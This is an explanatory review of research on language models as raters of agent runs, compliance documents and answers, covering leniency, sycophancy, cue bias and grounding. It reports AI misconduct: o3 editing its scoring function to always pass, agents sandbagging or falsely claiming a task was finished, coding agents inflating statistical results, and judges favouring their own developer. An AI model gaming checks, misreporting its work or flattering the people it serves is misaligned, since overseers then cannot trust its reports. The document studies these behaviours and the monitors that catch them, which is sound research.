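An AI agent that operates a computer leaves a record of its screenshots, actions and reasoning. To judge whether the agent did what the user asked, a rater has to compare that record with the instruction. *OSReward* collected 1,019 such records from web browsers, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each record independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents succeeded in 440 runs and failed in 579, so violations make up about 57% of this test, compared with about 7.5% of the labelled comments in the code-feedback study.

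The 27 models that rated these runs saw the full written record and the last five screenshots. For 23 of them, the acceptance rate was higher than the violation detection rate. These are some of the results, including those on a subset of 284 difficult runs, many of which had initially divided the human reviewers:

| Rater | Successes accepted | Failures detected | Difficult successes accepted | Difficult failures detected |
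|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the most accurate and close to balanced. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly leaned strict, GPT-5.4 mini less so. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost every difficult run, whether or not the agent had finished the task.

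The researchers also sorted the raters' mistakes by type. Accepting an unfinished task made up two thirds of all errors, and they report that it was every rater's most common error, at 48% or more of its mistakes. The 48% minimum can't be right for GPT-5.2. Its rates imply about 119 wrongly rejected successes and 45 wrongly accepted failures of any kind, so accepting unfinished tasks could account for at most 27% of its errors. For all the raters combined, the finding is convincing, since wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one.

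Often the agent had wrongly reported that it was done, and the rater accepted the claim even though the prompt warned that the record might wrongly claim success. The researchers think raters rely too much on the agent's own account. In their tests, removing the written record changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the rater saw changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as change when the same model rates the same run twice with some randomness.

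This shows that the written record matters a great deal, but it's weaker evidence that the agent's claims mislead the raters, because the record contains the agent's actions as well as its opinion of them. Removing the record also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so on balance the record helped. Removing only the reasoning lowered it by just 1.8 points. A more direct test would delete only the closing claim of success.

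Training can considerably change how lenient a rater is. Training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on nearly 100,000 examples of judged runs raised its violation detection rate from 59.9% to 86.0% but lowered its acceptance rate for successful runs from 98.9% to 86.6%. This would usually be a good trade-off for an auditor, although it means rejecting about one in seven successful runs.

### Logs in which models caught most violations

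*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) reported much higher detection rates. The study used logs of AI agents working on software and research tasks. The evaluation group METR had collected the logs, and human reviewers had labelled them for misbehaviour. Some agents had cheated to get a better score (*reward hacking*), and others had hidden what they could do (*sandbagging*). Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

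They compared the raters at a false-positive rate of 5%, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of 95%. At that level, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Most raters in the code-feedback study had a similar acceptance rate but caught less than a quarter of the invalid comments.

Newer models are probably part of the explanation, but the violations were also different. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that it always passed, and had written in its reasoning what this would achieve. Every rater recognised this as cheating. The sandbagging was less obvious because the researchers who produced those logs had typically told a model to sabotage its task, then edited the instruction out of its reasoning.

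Hall and Thompson's comparison fixes the false-positive rate, so it leaves out part of the problem of leniency. It measures how well a model separates good logs from bad ones once someone has chosen the cut-off, but a company that asks a model "does this comply?" gets whatever cut-off the model happens to use. A model could do very well in the comparison and still be lenient by default.

The high detection rates come with many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. A rater that detects 80% of it, with a 5% false-positive rate, catches 80 of the bad logs and wrongly flags 495 good ones. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in the study itself. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where it's essential to catch nearly every case, but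 are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

### Good-looking work with something missing

Leniency of this kind is not new. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had models mark answers to 400 trivia questions against a list of correct answers. The task is so simple that human markers agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. To estimate leniency, they assumed that a rater judges a share *c* of the answers properly. On the rest, it gives a verdict unrelated to the truth and says "correct" with probability *m*. An *m* of 0.5 means no lean, and anything higher means leniency. The two rates follow directly:

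acceptance rate = c + (1 − c)m

violation detection rate = c + (1 − c)(1 − m)

GPT-4 Turbo had a *c* of 0.87 and an *m* of 0.69, which gives an acceptance rate of 96% and a detection rate of 91%. Llama 2 70B had an *m* of 0.99, so it answered "correct" almost every time it was unsure, and its detection rate was only 66%. Seven of the eight models with published estimates leaned lenient. The exception was JudgeLM, a model made specifically for rating, which had an *m* of 0.19.

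The estimates are rough. Thakur and colleagues also found that the raters closest to the human markers wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. This is compatible with a high *m* only if there were far more right answers than wrong ones.

Their breakdown of wrong answers is more informative than the averages. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of errors of the kind where an answer named a wrong person, such as James I. It caught only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as one that gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. Llama 3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%. Many quizmasters would accept "Edward", so the low figures partly reflect a disagreement about how strict to be, but the markers' guidelines treated such answers as wrong.

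Most of the lenient cases seem to involve work that looked right but lacked something important. The Polish scripts had the form and tone of a judgment but lacked sound legal reasoning. The agents' records read like those of a finished task, but the last step hadn't happened. Both contained most of what a reader would expect to see, so a rater that gave credit for it would reach a favourable verdict.

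This appears to contradict the studies of loan files and software settings, in which models were often too quick to report that something was missing. The likely reason is that the raters were asked different questions. In those studies, they checked for each item named on a list, such as an industry risk analysis. A rater that has to decide whether a whole task is complete must first work out what ought to be there. *OSReward* suggests that explicitly telling raters to verify completion might help, but does not test this.

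A list of criteria doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had a separate criterion for legal provisions and still gave 28 out of 30 three times. One of the scripts had cited an Article 514(4) that doesn't exist. A confident citation can seem to satisfy a broad question such as "Does the script cite the applicable law correctly?", whereas "Does Article 514(4) exist?" would have been harder to get wrong.

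### How far this applies to compliance documents

Four of the models in the EU AI Act test also appear in these studies, which gives some idea of whether a model that is lenient or strict on one task is also that way on another.

| Model | Signed error on the EU AI Act excerpts (1-to-5 scale) | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.458 | Agent runs: accepted 96.8% of successes, detected 69.0% of failures. Legal exam: about 63 points too high |
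| GPT-5 | −0.067 | Agent runs: accepted 86.8%, detected 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.108 | Agent runs: accepted 95.5%, detected 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.225 | Code comments: accepted 83.8%, detected 53.5% |

GPT-4o was lenient every time, and GPT-5 was close to balanced on both of its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly strict with the legal excerpts but clearly lenient with the agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly strict compared with other models in both of its tests, but it still missed nearly half of the invalid comments. A model's record on one task is some guide to how lenient or strict it will be on another, but a company would be unwise to rely on that record without testing the model on the kind of documents the company uses.

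Real compliance files may be harder to rate than the AI Act excerpts because they usually include the company's claim that it complies, much as the agents' records included a claim that the agents had finished. If such claims sway raters, a model that looked balanced on the excerpts could be lenient on real files.

Raters may also be lenient because the text resembles their own, in which case the missing element may matter less. Models produced all of the work in these studies, from the code comments to the exam scripts, and a model also wrote the AI Act excerpts. The loan files and software settings, where over-flagging was common, came largely from people. None of these studies had the same rater judge human-written and model-written versions of the same work, so they can't separate the two explanations. The distinction would matter to an auditor because companies can now have a model draft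 their compliance documents.

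## Why a model gives favourable ratings and yields to the people involved

o3 mini rated more than half of the EU AI Act excerpts above the experts, but the comparison doesn't explain why. Most research on the causes of leniency comes from outside compliance, from studies of models that answer questions, mark answers or analyse data. It explains sycophancy fairly well, since training on human preferences can clearly reward agreement. It is much less helpful about why a model would be lenient when nobody in the prompt has stated a wish.

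### Public writing about companies

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it from the web. Companies write much of the web text about themselves, including press releases, customer stories and privacy policies, and few publish accounts of audits they failed. A model that has seen many polished company descriptions followed by approval might predict approval after another one, such as the lender's two pages on its logs.

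This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that choose the better of two answers. Length, attractive formatting and answer order still swayed many of them, and they suggest that pretraining on text embeds such preferences deeply. But these models had almost certainly learned from human preferences as well, so the test can't show which kind of training caused the bias. A preference for tidy formatting is also quite different from a habit of approving companies.

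The results on the AI Act excerpts are evidence against public writing in the training data as the main cause. The ten models were presumably trained on much of the same public writing, yet five of them were stricter than the experts. GPT-4o became more lenient without the text of the Act, perhaps because it relied on what it had learned in training, or perhaps because it missed more breaches without the rule to compare against. A developer could test this cause by having the same model rate documents before and after its later training. If the leniency appeared only afterwards, public writing would be a poor explanation.

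### How preference training rewards agreement

Developers next train the model to give answers that people like, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual steps. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good example answers. Human annotators then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

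Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias among the annotators can grow during this process. Suppose users write that their logs meet Article 12 when they don't. Some of the model's answers agree with them and others correct the mistake. The annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they share the misconception. The standard reward model assumes that these choices depend on the difference between the two rewards:

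P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

To reproduce a 60% preference, the reward for agreeing must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another, the result is simple:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards reward. A model that originally agreed 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 66% of the time at β = 5. At β = 5, the model would therefore agree with most of these mistaken users, even though the annotators had only a mild preference for agreement. A model that was already sure of the facts, and agreed only 0.1% of the time at first, would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

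Real answers vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. When β is high, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement, even if most agreeing answers have low rewards.

Training can also reduce agreement, even when annotators choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose that in 90% of comparisons, they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the other 10%, the agreeing answer contains a glaring error, and they choose it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the penalty for the glaring error is large enough to give agreeing answers a lower average reward, so gentle training would make the model correct users more often.

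Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user who suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Although the reward models scored correction higher on average for most prompts, a model that had gone through full preference training was still more sycophantic overall than its earlier version.

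There is also evidence that people like agreement. Stanford (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which chatbots giving personal advice affirmed users' behaviour too readily, even when it was harmful or illegal. Users preferred the agreeable models and became more convinced that they themselves were right. An incident with GPT-4o is consistent with this. An update in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, which OpenAI attributed to how it had weighted feedback signals (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *SpecEval*).

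The theory of Shapira and colleagues does not directly explain GPT-4o's lenient compliance ratings, because it is about users who state a false belief, and the prompt in the AI Act test contained no such belief. Preference training could still have made GPT-4o lenient if it taught the model to be positive in general, or if the model treated the developer's text as coming from a user it should please. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the five strict models had presumably gone through preference training too.

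Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model agree more. They did not train a model with this penalty. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a response endorses the user's view only through what it emphasises.

### The wording of the question

A user can ask a model either "Does this system comply?" or "Does this system breach the rule?". A model that tends to say "yes" would be too lenient when asked the first question and too strict when asked the second.

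Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested this with 14 models. They asked about each item twice, once whether it had a property and once whether it lacked it. The items were 1,000 answers to check for truth, 1,000 texts to check for toxicity, 1,000 sentences to check for grammar, and 300 chatbot responses that might give usable help with something prohibited. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions. These are some of the results:

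| Model | Contradictory pairs | Lean towards "yes", in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |

Even the most consistent model contradicted itself on about one pair in 18, and the models often gave flawed reasons to justify the contradiction. Most of the larger models leaned only slightly towards "yes" or "no", however, and all four OpenAI models leaned towards "no". Asking GPT-4o whether a system complies should therefore make it very slightly strict, yet it was lenient on the AI Act excerpts, the Polish exam and the agent runs. Positive or negative wording can't explain this leniency, though yes-or-no answers affect ratings in other ways.

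Hwang and colleagues tested only negation, but people can slant a question in other ways. For example, "How does this system satisfy Article 12?" assumes that the system complies. *FramingQA* (2026), a set of test questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, treats this as a separate problem from social pressure, because the model reasons from a false assumption in the question. Even an auditor with no stake in the result can get a lenient rating by accident, by copying the heading of a compliance template into the prompt.

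Instructions about severity have a much larger effect. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that instructing models to mark answers strictly lowered the average score from about 8.5 to about 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. The lower scores were not necessarily more accurate, because strong models had written the answers and many may have deserved an 8 or 9. But a three-point drop suggests that the level of a model's scores depends heavily on what the prompt asks for, and a compliance team that never specifies how strict to be leaves the model to set that level.

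### The audited party's own claims

Companies usually praise their own work in their files, but the AI Act excerpts were written to avoid such praise. A rater that treats the praise as evidence will give a higher rating than one that looks only at what the system does.

Xu and colleagues measured how much such statements affect marks when the work stays the same. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine standard tests and added favourable or unfavourable cues, such as a famous or an outdated source, reviewers' opinions, or a claim about how the answer was prepared. Seven models then marked the answers under the strict instruction.

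One cue, the statement "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined", clearly raised scores. A company might write something very similar about its own documentation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the cue added 0.8 points on average, from 0.4 on school mathematics to more than 1.1 on graduate-level science. However, a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the score by about half a point. Perhaps the model treated the note as an attempt at manipulation, but the scores alone don't show that.

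Unfavourable cues had a much larger effect. With the same model, a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.6 points. All seven models showed this asymmetry. Ratings from GPT-4.1, the least affected, fell by 0.36 points on average with unfavourable cues and rose by only 0.02 with the favourable cues that tend to raise scores. Praise alone is therefore unlikely to make a strong model very lenient. However, an audited party writes its own file and has no reason to include unfavourable cues, so the asymmetry offers little protection.

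Zhou and colleagues used a harder test, in which the cue supports the worse answer. They took pairs of answers in which human annotators had preferred one, added a feature such as an authoritative citation or a confident tone to the other, and weakened that feature in the preferred one. The table gives the share of originally correct choices that these changes overturned.

| Model | Citation | Confident tone | Agreement with the user |
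|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 39.7% |

These figures overstate the effect of the cues on the better models. Across all 12 types of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones but also 291 wrong choices to correct ones, which suggests that many of its changes were unrelated to the bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 changes for the worse and only 118 for the better. Models built specifically for judging were no less susceptible. A confident tone made one such model, Prometheus 7B, change 68% of its correct choices.

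Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that deliberately persuasive language can also bias the scores that models give to answers in mathematics, where style should be irrelevant.

These studies make it plausible that a company's claims raise its rating, but all of them use general questions and answers. "Carefully revised" is also vaguer than "our logs fully meet Article 12", which addresses exactly what the rater must decide. Adding such claims to half of the AI Act excerpts and comparing the ratings would be an easy and direct test. If the ratings stayed the same, that would rule out the company's claims as an explanation for the favourable ratings.

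### What happens inside the model

Xu and colleagues also looked at the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. This requires models whose internals are open, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B.

For each answer, they recorded the activations with and without a cue and took the difference. For any one type of cue, the differences pointed in similar directions, and a handful of directions (three to five) captured most of the pattern in a late layer of Llama. This suggests that each type of cue has a recognisable effect inside the model. But a recognisable effect might have nothing to do with the score, so they intervened:

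new activation = old activation + α × bias direction

Applying a positive α to an answer without the cue made the model score it as if the cue were there, and applying a negative α to an answer with the cue brought its score back close to the original. Random directions of the same strength changed the scores by at most about a tenth as much. Directions from a different type of cue had an intermediate effect, so the biases partly overlap.

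The activations also helped to predict which answers would lose at least a point because of an unfavourable cue. On three tests not used to build the predictor, it scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that saw only the text scored 0.63.

This is good evidence that a surface cue can change a score through a specific internal pathway, even when the answer's content is the same. It is weaker evidence about leniency, because the interventions used three types of *unfavourable* cue and so explain unfairly low scores. Nobody has shown that the same method would find a direction for excessive generosity towards a company. Xu and colleagues also chose examples where the score had moved by more than a set threshold, which makes a clear direction easier to find. A direction in the activations shows how the bias operates, but not whether the bias came from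 pretraining or preference training.

### Pressure from a user, a client or the audited party

A model that rates compliance can be sycophantic towards several parties. The user may be a lawyer at a lender who wants to launch on Monday. A consultant may mention that the client expects a clean report. The audited party can apply pressure even if it writes none of the prompt, because the model reads that party's documents and may see its reply to a draft finding.

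In each case, a tester can keep the evidence fixed, change only the stated wish and count how often the rating changes. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They recommend terms like "agreeableness bias" for studies without such a measure. People's perception matters for chatbots, but a compliance rating that rises from 2 to 4 because of a launch date is wrong regardless of how people perceive it.

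Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, ran this kind of test on four summaries of statistical results. One showed a real effect, one showed an apparent effect due to differences in text length (a *confound*), one showed strong evidence of no effect, and one had too little data to tell. A model received each summary with each of four instructions, 30 times per combination, for 480 responses in total. A second model, which knew the correct interpretation, checked whether each response had misrepresented the facts and whether its tone had changed.

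| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for positive signs | Request for brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confound | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincing absence of an effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The percentages are the shares of responses that made a wrong factual claim. When asked for brutal criticism, the model nearly always cast doubt on the real effect, for example by questioning the sample size. When asked to look for positive signs, it mostly kept the facts right and changed the tone. On the data that convincingly showed no effect, 90% of those responses shifted in tone and none reached a wrong conclusion.

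Most of the responses behind the 100% in the last row were wrong because they declared that there was no effect, when the data were too sparse to tell. The user wanted evidence of an effect, and these responses correctly refused to report one, so the figure isn't a sign of extreme sycophancy. Only five of the 480 responses presented the results as better than they were. Pressure to be positive therefore almost never made a finding too favourable in this test, although pressure to be negative often made one unfairly harsh.

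A shift in tone is still a risk for an auditor. A report can correctly state that the logs omit failed logins and surround that finding with so much praise that the board overlooks it. But if the rating stays at 2, anyone who reads the rating sees the correct assessment.

The results come from only four summaries, and 30 responses to the same summary are not 30 separate cases. The user who asked for brutal criticism also told the model to focus exclusively on weaknesses, and so had arguably requested a one-sided answer. A passing remark that the client hopes for a good result might have much less effect.

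A Stanford study led by Samuel Asher, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), put more realistic pressure on two AI agents that write code and analyse data. As Balani and Panda summarise it, the agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. When researchers openly asked for a statistically significant result, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described the same search for a better result as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and reported inflated results. They inflated the results more where the study design left more choices open.

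Compliance work involves many such choices. A rater might refuse a request to "make this a pass" but cooperate with a request to "set out the full range of reasonable readings of Article 12, including the most favourable". Lawyers routinely make requests like the second one, usually for good reasons, but the rater may then base its rating on the most favourable reading.

Sometimes the consequences of a bad rating push a model to be lenient. In *Context Over Content*, three models judged the same 1,520 responses from other models with and without being told what low scores would mean for the future of the model that wrote them. Over 18,240 judgments, the judges were consistently more lenient when told. However, Rilke and Sliwka found that having a bonus at stake did not change their model's ratings. An auditor could easily leave the consequences for a company that fails out of the prompt.

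### When changing the answer is right

Audited parties often get to comment on a draft finding. Suppose the rater gives the lender a 2, and the lender replies that the rater overlooked a paragraph about failed logins. The rater should change its rating if the paragraph is there, but not if the lender merely insists that a 2 is unfair. A test that only counts changed ratings treats a change in either case as sycophancy.

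Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how misleading that count can be. They gave 11 recent models a question with an answer already in the conversation, usually the model's own, then added one line of pushback and asked again. In a control version, they deleted only the pushback. Subtracting the answer changes seen in the control matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for about a quarter of its answers in part of an arithmetic task.

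The arithmetic task also had known right answers, so Huang and Zhang could tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or just giving in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed many answers when a user confidently disagreed, usually after redoing the calculation. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after an adjustment. Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and showed no working for most of its changes. Both models would look sycophantic on a simple count of changed answers, although only Haiku was making its answers worse.

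The type of pushback matters just as much. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved 38 points when a user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 when a user mildly questioned its answer. Haiku moved 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the mild questioning. Across ten of the models, those that yielded most to opinions were no more likely than the others to yield to questioning. A company that tests its rater only with "Are you sure?" could therefore miss that it yields heavily to "I think this complies".

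An opposing opinion also swayed models more when they were already unsure, with an effect about 40 points larger than on questions they had answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 5 was the exception and did not yield at any level of uncertainty. Most raters are probably least certain about borderline compliance cases, where an audited party also has the most to gain from arguing. A test made up of clear passes and failures would make a rater that yields when unsure look much more resistant than it is.

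The moral questions had no agreed right answers, and the arithmetic was very unlike legal analysis. A compliance version would need two sets of replies to a draft finding, one that points to real evidence and one that only complains. A good rater would change its rating in response to the first set but not the second.

### Whether models favour their own developer

A rater can also have a tie to the audited party that isn't stated in the prompt. For example, an AI company might use its own model to check whether it meets its compliance obligations. The tie is even closer when a model judges its own actions.

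*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down controversies about the company that made them more than those about other companies. The estimate was positive for all 13 models and clearly above zero for 12. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the most partial at +0.183, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 at +0.133. Anthropic's models ranged from +0.037 to +0.057 and OpenAI's from +0.031 to +0.047. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest estimate, +0.017, which is compatible with no partiality.

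*Value Leakage* (2026) found a less uniform pattern with two questions about AI companies. One asked for the chance that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave more favourable answers when the prompt mentioned Anthropic than when it mentioned another company. GPT models were neutral towards OpenAI, and Gemini models leaned against Google. The two studies' results match for Claude but not quite for GPT, whose partiality may be too small to show up with every question.

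The study by Ahmed and colleagues is the closest to a compliance rating. They tested whether AI models follow the rules their developers publish for them, and used each developer's own model as the judge. The judges rated 82% of responses from Anthropic's model as compliant, compared with 76% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. The scores were similar when the researchers averaged the ratings of three judges, one from each company, which suggests that the developers' own models did not give especially favourable ratings.

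That comparison is not very sensitive, because the average includes the developer's own model. If that model were six percentage points more generous than the other two, its score would differ from the average by only four points. The models were also older than those in the two studies from 2026, and didn't include Grok, which was the most partial.

Rating an AI company's compliance file with another developer's model is a sensible precaution, but it addresses only a small part of the problem. OpenAI made both o3 mini and o3, yet their average ratings of the AI Act excerpts, which were unrelated to OpenAI, differed by more than 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

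## Limiting the rater to the supplied material

A rater that knows a company's reputation may let it affect the rating. Grounding, which limits the rater to the supplied material, is a remedy that reduces some errors. However, GPT-4o kept nearly four fifths of its leniency even with the text of the AI Act in the prompt. Grounding also can't protect against a misleading file, which is a risk because the audited company usually wrote it.

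### What a grounded prompt contains

An auditor checking the lender's logs against Article 12 would build the prompt in five steps:

1. Paste in the rule, in the version that applied at the time.
2. Paste in the evidence, such as the two pages on logging and perhaps a sample of the logs.
3. Forbid the rater from using anything else it knows.
4. Require a quotation from the evidence for each finding.
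5. Say what the rater should do when the evidence is missing.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review research papers, includes a judge prompt with several of these elements. It tells the judge to "Use ONLY the provided text" and to return "insufficient" if evidence is missing. But it also defines "contradicted" to include cases where the judge found no supporting evidence, so a judge that finds no evidence could choose either answer. In an audit, "insufficient" would lead to a question for the lender, while "contradicted" would count as a breach.

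Quotations make a rating much easier to check, but an accurate quotation can be poor evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support. A lenient rater might quote "the system records all major events" as proof that the lender logs failed logins. A simple program can confirm that the sentence is in the file, but someone still has to decide whether it is enough to support the rating.

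Few studies test all five steps together. Most supply the rule, supply the evidence or exclude the model's memory, and these changes have quite different effects.

### Supplying the rule

Marino and colleagues tested how the rule affected GPT-4o. In one version of the prompt, they replaced the text of each article with its number, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about the Act in training.

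| GPT-4o's prompt | Signed error | Average size of error | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the text of the article | +0.458 | 0.558 | 0.775 |
| With only the article's number | +0.583 | 0.717 | 0.654 |

Over the 120 excerpts, removing the rule from the prompt added about 19 points of error, about 17 of them in the company's favour. The rule therefore made this model more accurate and less lenient.

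Most of the leniency remained even with the text, though, and the prompt met most of the other conditions for grounding. It contained all the evidence and instructed the model to base its score strictly on the cited article. The companies were fictional, so the model had no prior knowledge of them. o3 mini was even more lenient under the same conditions. Outside knowledge of the companies can't explain these errors, so most of the leniency must come from how the models judge the supplied material.

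Changing the tone of the prompt had a larger effect than supplying the law. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair", its signed error fell to +0.125, but its errors became larger on average (0.642) because it marked more excerpts too low.

Limiting the rater to the supplied material matters less in easy cases, such as the enforcement cases that Sadhu and colleagues used. A model hardly needs the text of a data protection law to flag the sale of medical records without consent.

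Limiting the rater to the supplied material matters more when the law has changed. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that models did well on separate questions about the versions of a statute and when each applies, but often chose the wrong version for a case. Their most common error was applying the new law where the old one governed. An auditor who reviews a loan from 2023 should therefore supply the rule in force in 2023, even if the model can recite it.

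The auditor also has to supply the right text, because the rater may not detect a mistake. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that models answering legal questions tended to rely too heavily on authoritative but false references that conflicted with information from their training. If the lender's file states that Article 12 "requires only the logging of major events", for example, a rater might accept that as the law. Taking the rule from an official source and clearly labelling it as the only statement of the rule should reduce this risk, though I know of no test that measures by how much.

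### Supplying the evidence

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5 mini rate three groups of people with increasingly objective evidence. On one scale, the model had to place each person in a fifth of their group, from 1 for the bottom 20% to 5 for the top 20%, so correct ratings would average about 3.

The first group was the chief executives of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index. The model was given only each person's name and company and rated their performance in 2024. It put 0.2% of them, one person out of about 500, in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next fifth. Its average rating was 3.57.

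For the second group, the model read 540 applications for three junior jobs. A separate instance of the same model had written each application to match a randomly chosen quality level, which served as the correct rating. The researchers' regression implies that, even with this evidence, the ratings were about 0.68 points too high on average, slightly more than for the chief executives. The average size of the errors, ignoring direction, was also 0.68, so nearly every error favoured the applicant.

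Some of that error may come from the writer instead of the rater. One application meant for the bottom fifth was a single rambling sentence, but it also mentioned a business degree, punctuality and a willingness to work long hours, so many recruiters might rank it higher.

The third group consisted of real workers from an earlier experiment, who had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. The model saw a worker's score on one random page, along with the average and spread for 780 workers. This time the leniency disappeared. When the model had to estimate each worker's overall percentage on a scale from 0 to 100, its ratings followed a simple formula almost perfectly:

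rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker whose page score was average, 42.5%, got a rating of 42.5. A worker with 90% got about 67, and one with 10% got about 25. The last two ratings are closer to the average than the page scores because a single page is a noisy measure. A very good or very bad page is partly luck, so the best estimate of the worker's overall result lies nearer the average. This is a different effect from the central tendency described earlier.

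Human raters, given the same information, rated workers 9.7 points higher when they knew that their rating would determine the worker's bonus. The same knowledge changed the model's ratings by less than a tenth of a point. The model's ratings were also closer than the human ratings to the workers' true results, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one.

More evidence does not always make a model less lenient, as the job applications show. The three tasks also differ in many ways besides the amount of evidence. The workers' task had numbers instead of prose, a precise definition of good performance, and figures for the whole group to compare against. A model applying a formula has little room to be generous, which may also explain why the bonus made no difference. The judges in *Context Over Content* were rating written answers, and they did become more lenient when told about the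 consequences.

Another difference is that the applications were written as applicants' descriptions of themselves, whereas the workers' scores were measured. A lender's file is usually more like a job application. To find out how much this difference matters, a researcher could have a model rate the same workers twice, once from their page scores and once from their own accounts of how well they did.

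### Whether models obey "supplied text only"

An auditor can tell a rater to ignore what it learned in training, but can't see from a single rating whether it did. Researchers test this by supplying a text that contradicts what the model learned.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this with simple facts, such as who directed a film. Five models received a false one-sentence document and were told to answer "Based ONLY on" it, without prior knowledge. All five followed the document essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. The models could evidently recognise many of the false statements, but whether they rejected them depended on the instruction.

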